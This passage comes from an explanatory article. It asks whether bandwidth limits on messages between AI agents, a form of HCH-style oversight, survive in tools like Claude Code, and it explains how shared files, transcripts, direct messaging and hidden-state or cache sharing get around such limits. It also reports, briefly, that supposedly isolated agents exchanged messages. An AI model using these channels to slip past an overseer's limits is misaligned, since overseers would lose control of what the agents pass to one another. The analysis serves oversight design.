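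Claude Code treats a subagent's long-term memory similarly. A subagent can keep notes in a folder that persists between conversations. When it starts, it sees the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever is shorter. The cap applies only to this automatic loading, and the subagent can still open the rest of the file. Recursive language models cap printed output in much the same way.

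### Why return a path instead of the text?

Anthropic recommends that research subagents store large pieces of work and pass "lightweight references" to the lead agent. This suits code, reports and charts, which a lead agent may damage by rewriting. Anthropic compares the problem to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it from one to the next. If each retelling preserved 90% of the details, about 73% would remain after three retellings.

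References also use fewer tokens. Suppose one subagent writes a 20,000-token report and another has to check it. Without shared storage, the lead agent has to read all 20,000 tokens and write them again for the checker. If the report is saved in shared storage, the lead agent can pass on its path, which is perhaps 20 tokens, and the checker opens the original.

Another reason is that long outputs crowd the context window. OpenAI calls it "context pollution" when useful information gets buried under test logs, search results and other noise. "Context rot" is when a model performs worse as its conversation fills with less relevant details. Passing a path keeps these details out of the parent's conversation, but the parent can still read them if it needs to.

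The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, has a similar feature called a resource link. A tool can return a document's address instead of its contents, and the program running the model can fetch the document later.

These references do much of what pointers do in HCH, but they don't limit what an agent can read. A node in Ought's design can open only the pointers it has received, whereas an agent with access to a folder can open any file there, even if nobody gave it the path. It can find files by listing the folder's contents or searching every file for a word.

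Files can also change, unlike the data behind an HCH pointer. If a subagent returns the path `report.md` and another agent edits the file before the parent opens it, the parent will read a different text from the one the subagent meant. Anthropic warns that agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. Claude Code can avoid some of these conflicts by giving a subagent its own copy of the project.

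### How shared files and messages remove the bound

Show notes from the podcast publisher OCDevel repeat an example from Anthropic in which a subagent read about 6,100 tokens of files and returned a 420-token report, about a fifteenth as long. At up to 17.6 bits per token, the report could carry at most about 7,400 bits.

If a main agent starts 20 such subagents over a session, and each reads different files, how much the main agent can take in from them depends on which channels are open.

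| What the main agent can receive | Tokens | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reports of 420 tokens | 8,400 | 148,000 |
| The reports and every file the subagents read | 130,400 | 2.3 million |
| The reports and 100 further messages of 420 tokens from each subagent | 848,400 | 14.9 million |
| Any number of files and messages | No limit | No limit |

With the reports alone, the main agent would take in at most 8,400 tokens. But Claude Code's subagents work in the same project folder as the main agent by default, so the main agent can usually open the same files, which raises the maximum more than 15-fold. A strict cap of 420 tokens per message wouldn't prevent this, because every message in the third row already meets it.

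The context window doesn't restore the bound on an agent's total intake either. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code compacts it by replacing older material with a summary, and the agent can then read more.

Claude Code also saves each subagent's full transcript in a file and keeps it for 30 days by default. An agent with permission to read that file could see everything the subagent did, much as a participant in Patchwork could open the workspace behind an answer. Reading the transcript could help the agent check a suspicious report, but it's another channel that a limit on reports wouldn't cover.

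### Agents that message each other directly

In a basic HCH tree, two branches can communicate only through a node above both of them. Some newer frameworks remove this restriction. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which a lead agent starts several teammates and any teammate can message any other by name. Each agent's mailbox is a file that Claude Code checks for new messages. Claude Code rejects messages in the wrong format, but Anthropic gives no maximum length. The agents can also share a task list, from which teammates choose their next job.

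Five ordinary subagents can each communicate only with the lead, so they form five communicating pairs. Five teammates can also message each other, which adds ten pairs that don't include the lead, for a total of 15. A mistaken idea can therefore spread through the team without the lead reading it, like the self-spreading ideas Christiano worried about.

Anthropic has a good reason to let teammates message each other directly. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault tends to stop once it finds one plausible explanation. Anthropic suggests giving five teammates a different theory each and asking them to disprove one another's. Without direct messages, the lead would have to relay every objection and reply.

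Agents can message each other directly without belonging to a team. When a named Claude Code subagent starts, it may receive a list of the other named agents, and it can message them if it has the right tool. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature, agents can send a message to an existing agent and can list the whole tree of agents, including the latest task message each one received. An agent can therefore read instructions meant for another branch even if nobody sends them to it.

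Subagents in Anthropic's 2025 research system couldn't coordinate with each other while they worked, which Anthropic regarded as a bottleneck. The lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish. This was simpler to build but slow, and Anthropic expected to accept more complexity in return for better performance. The subagents were isolated for engineering reasons, so this kind of isolation may disappear as the engineering improves.

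Attempts to isolate agents can also fail. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

### Checking messages instead of shortening them

Claude Code relies partly on checking what messages contain. Before the main agent reads a subagent's final report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the program's own messages or mentions certain permission settings. It can add a warning or insert a backslash to make an imitation harmless, but it never removes or rewords anything. Claude Code also uses a header to tell the main agent that instructions in the report come from the subagent and don't carry the user's authority.

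This scan addresses some of the same attacks as the prompt-injection defences described earlier, but it doesn't reduce how much the main agent reads. It also covers only the report, so it would miss a malicious sentence in a file that the report points to.

In Claude Code's auto permission mode, a separate classifier reviews messages between agents and can block them before delivery. It also reviews a subagent's work and final report. A classifier can catch a short, dangerous message that would pass any length cap, but it can make mistakes. A cap is much easier to verify, since a program can count tokens without understanding them.

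### Could a developer add a bound?

Existing frameworks have some of the parts a developer would need to limit messages. Claude Code can run a developer's script, called a hook, before an agent uses a tool. The script receives the details of the action and can block it. Anthropic's example blocks database commands that would change data. A similar script could block messages over 400 characters to other agents, but not ordinary final reports, which don't go through the messaging tool.

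Fixed formats can limit messages much more tightly. In OpenAI's example of a Codex table job, every worker returns four fields, including a risk, a summary and a follow-up. All four contain free text, so the format doesn't limit the length of a report. But in one of OpenAI's examples for its multi-agent feature, a tool accepts only the words "alpha" and "beta", so an agent's choice between them carries one bit.

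A developer could design reports in the same way. If each report must give the risk as low, medium or high and the follow-up as yes or no, only six reports are possible, and each carries at most 2.6 bits. A parent that reads 1,000 of these takes in less than 2,600 bits, about a third of what one 420-token report can carry. The order of the reports would have to be fixed, because a varying order could also carry information. As with any short reply, the parent would also have little evidence to help it spot a mistake.

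Claude Code can run with a main agent whose only tool is the one that starts subagents. This agent couldn't open files, so it would have to pass their paths to subagents and ask about the contents, much like a node that handles data through unread pointers. But it would still load the project's standing instructions, and its subagents could still copy whole passages into their reports. To make it a low-bandwidth overseer, the developer would also have to restrict those instructions, the form of every report, and the number of reports the agent could receive.

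### What if agents exchange hidden states?

All these limits apply to text, but models can also communicate without it. A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and updates this vector at every layer. These intermediate vectors are its hidden states. To write a token, the model uses the final vector to choose one entry from its vocabulary, so most of the detail in the vector doesn't appear in the text.

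Researchers have explored systems in which one model passes hidden states directly to another. A model can also pass its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so that earlier text needn't be processed again. Either method can save time because the sender doesn't have to write a message one token at a time, and a receiver that reuses a cache doesn't have to reprocess the same text. However, the receiver must be able to use the sender's vectors. This may be fairly easy between two copies of the same model, but different models usually need a trained component to convert one model's vectors into the other's.

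These channels can carry far more information than text. The figures below assume a 32-layer model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. For every token, each layer stores 1,024 numbers as keys and 1,024 as values.

| What one agent sends | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| One token, from a vocabulary of 200,000 | 17.6 |
| A report of 420 tokens | 7,400 |
| One hidden state | 65,536 |
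| The key-value cache for one token | 1,048,576 |
| The key-value cache for 420 tokens | 440 million |

A single hidden state can hold as many bits as about 3,700 tokens of text. A rule that allowed one vector per message would therefore permit almost nine times as many bits as a 420-token cap, though it might sound stricter.

These figures are upper limits, and real messages carry much less. Many different vectors have nearly the same effect on the receiver, so the receiver can't use every bit. A cache also holds no more information than the text it came from, because anyone with the same model could recompute it from that text. The cache for 6,100 tokens takes 6.4 billion bits of memory, but the text can carry at most about 107,000 bits of information.

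Even so, sharing caches would weaken a limit on reports. If the subagent in Anthropic's example sent its cache instead of its 420-token summary, the parent would have access to everything the subagent had read. This would resemble a fork in reverse, with the child's whole context going to the parent. Forks already reuse stored processing of the parent's conversation, which makes them cheaper than fresh subagents that need the same context.

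Hidden states are also much harder to check than text. A person can read a suspicious report, and a classifier can look for instructions in it, but neither can read a list of 4,096 numbers that way. Testing all 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible vectors in advance would also be impossible. A designer could restore a small bound by allowing only vectors from a fixed list. With a list of 256 vectors, each message would carry 8 bits and testers could try every vector, but the agents would lose the extra capacity that hidden states offer.
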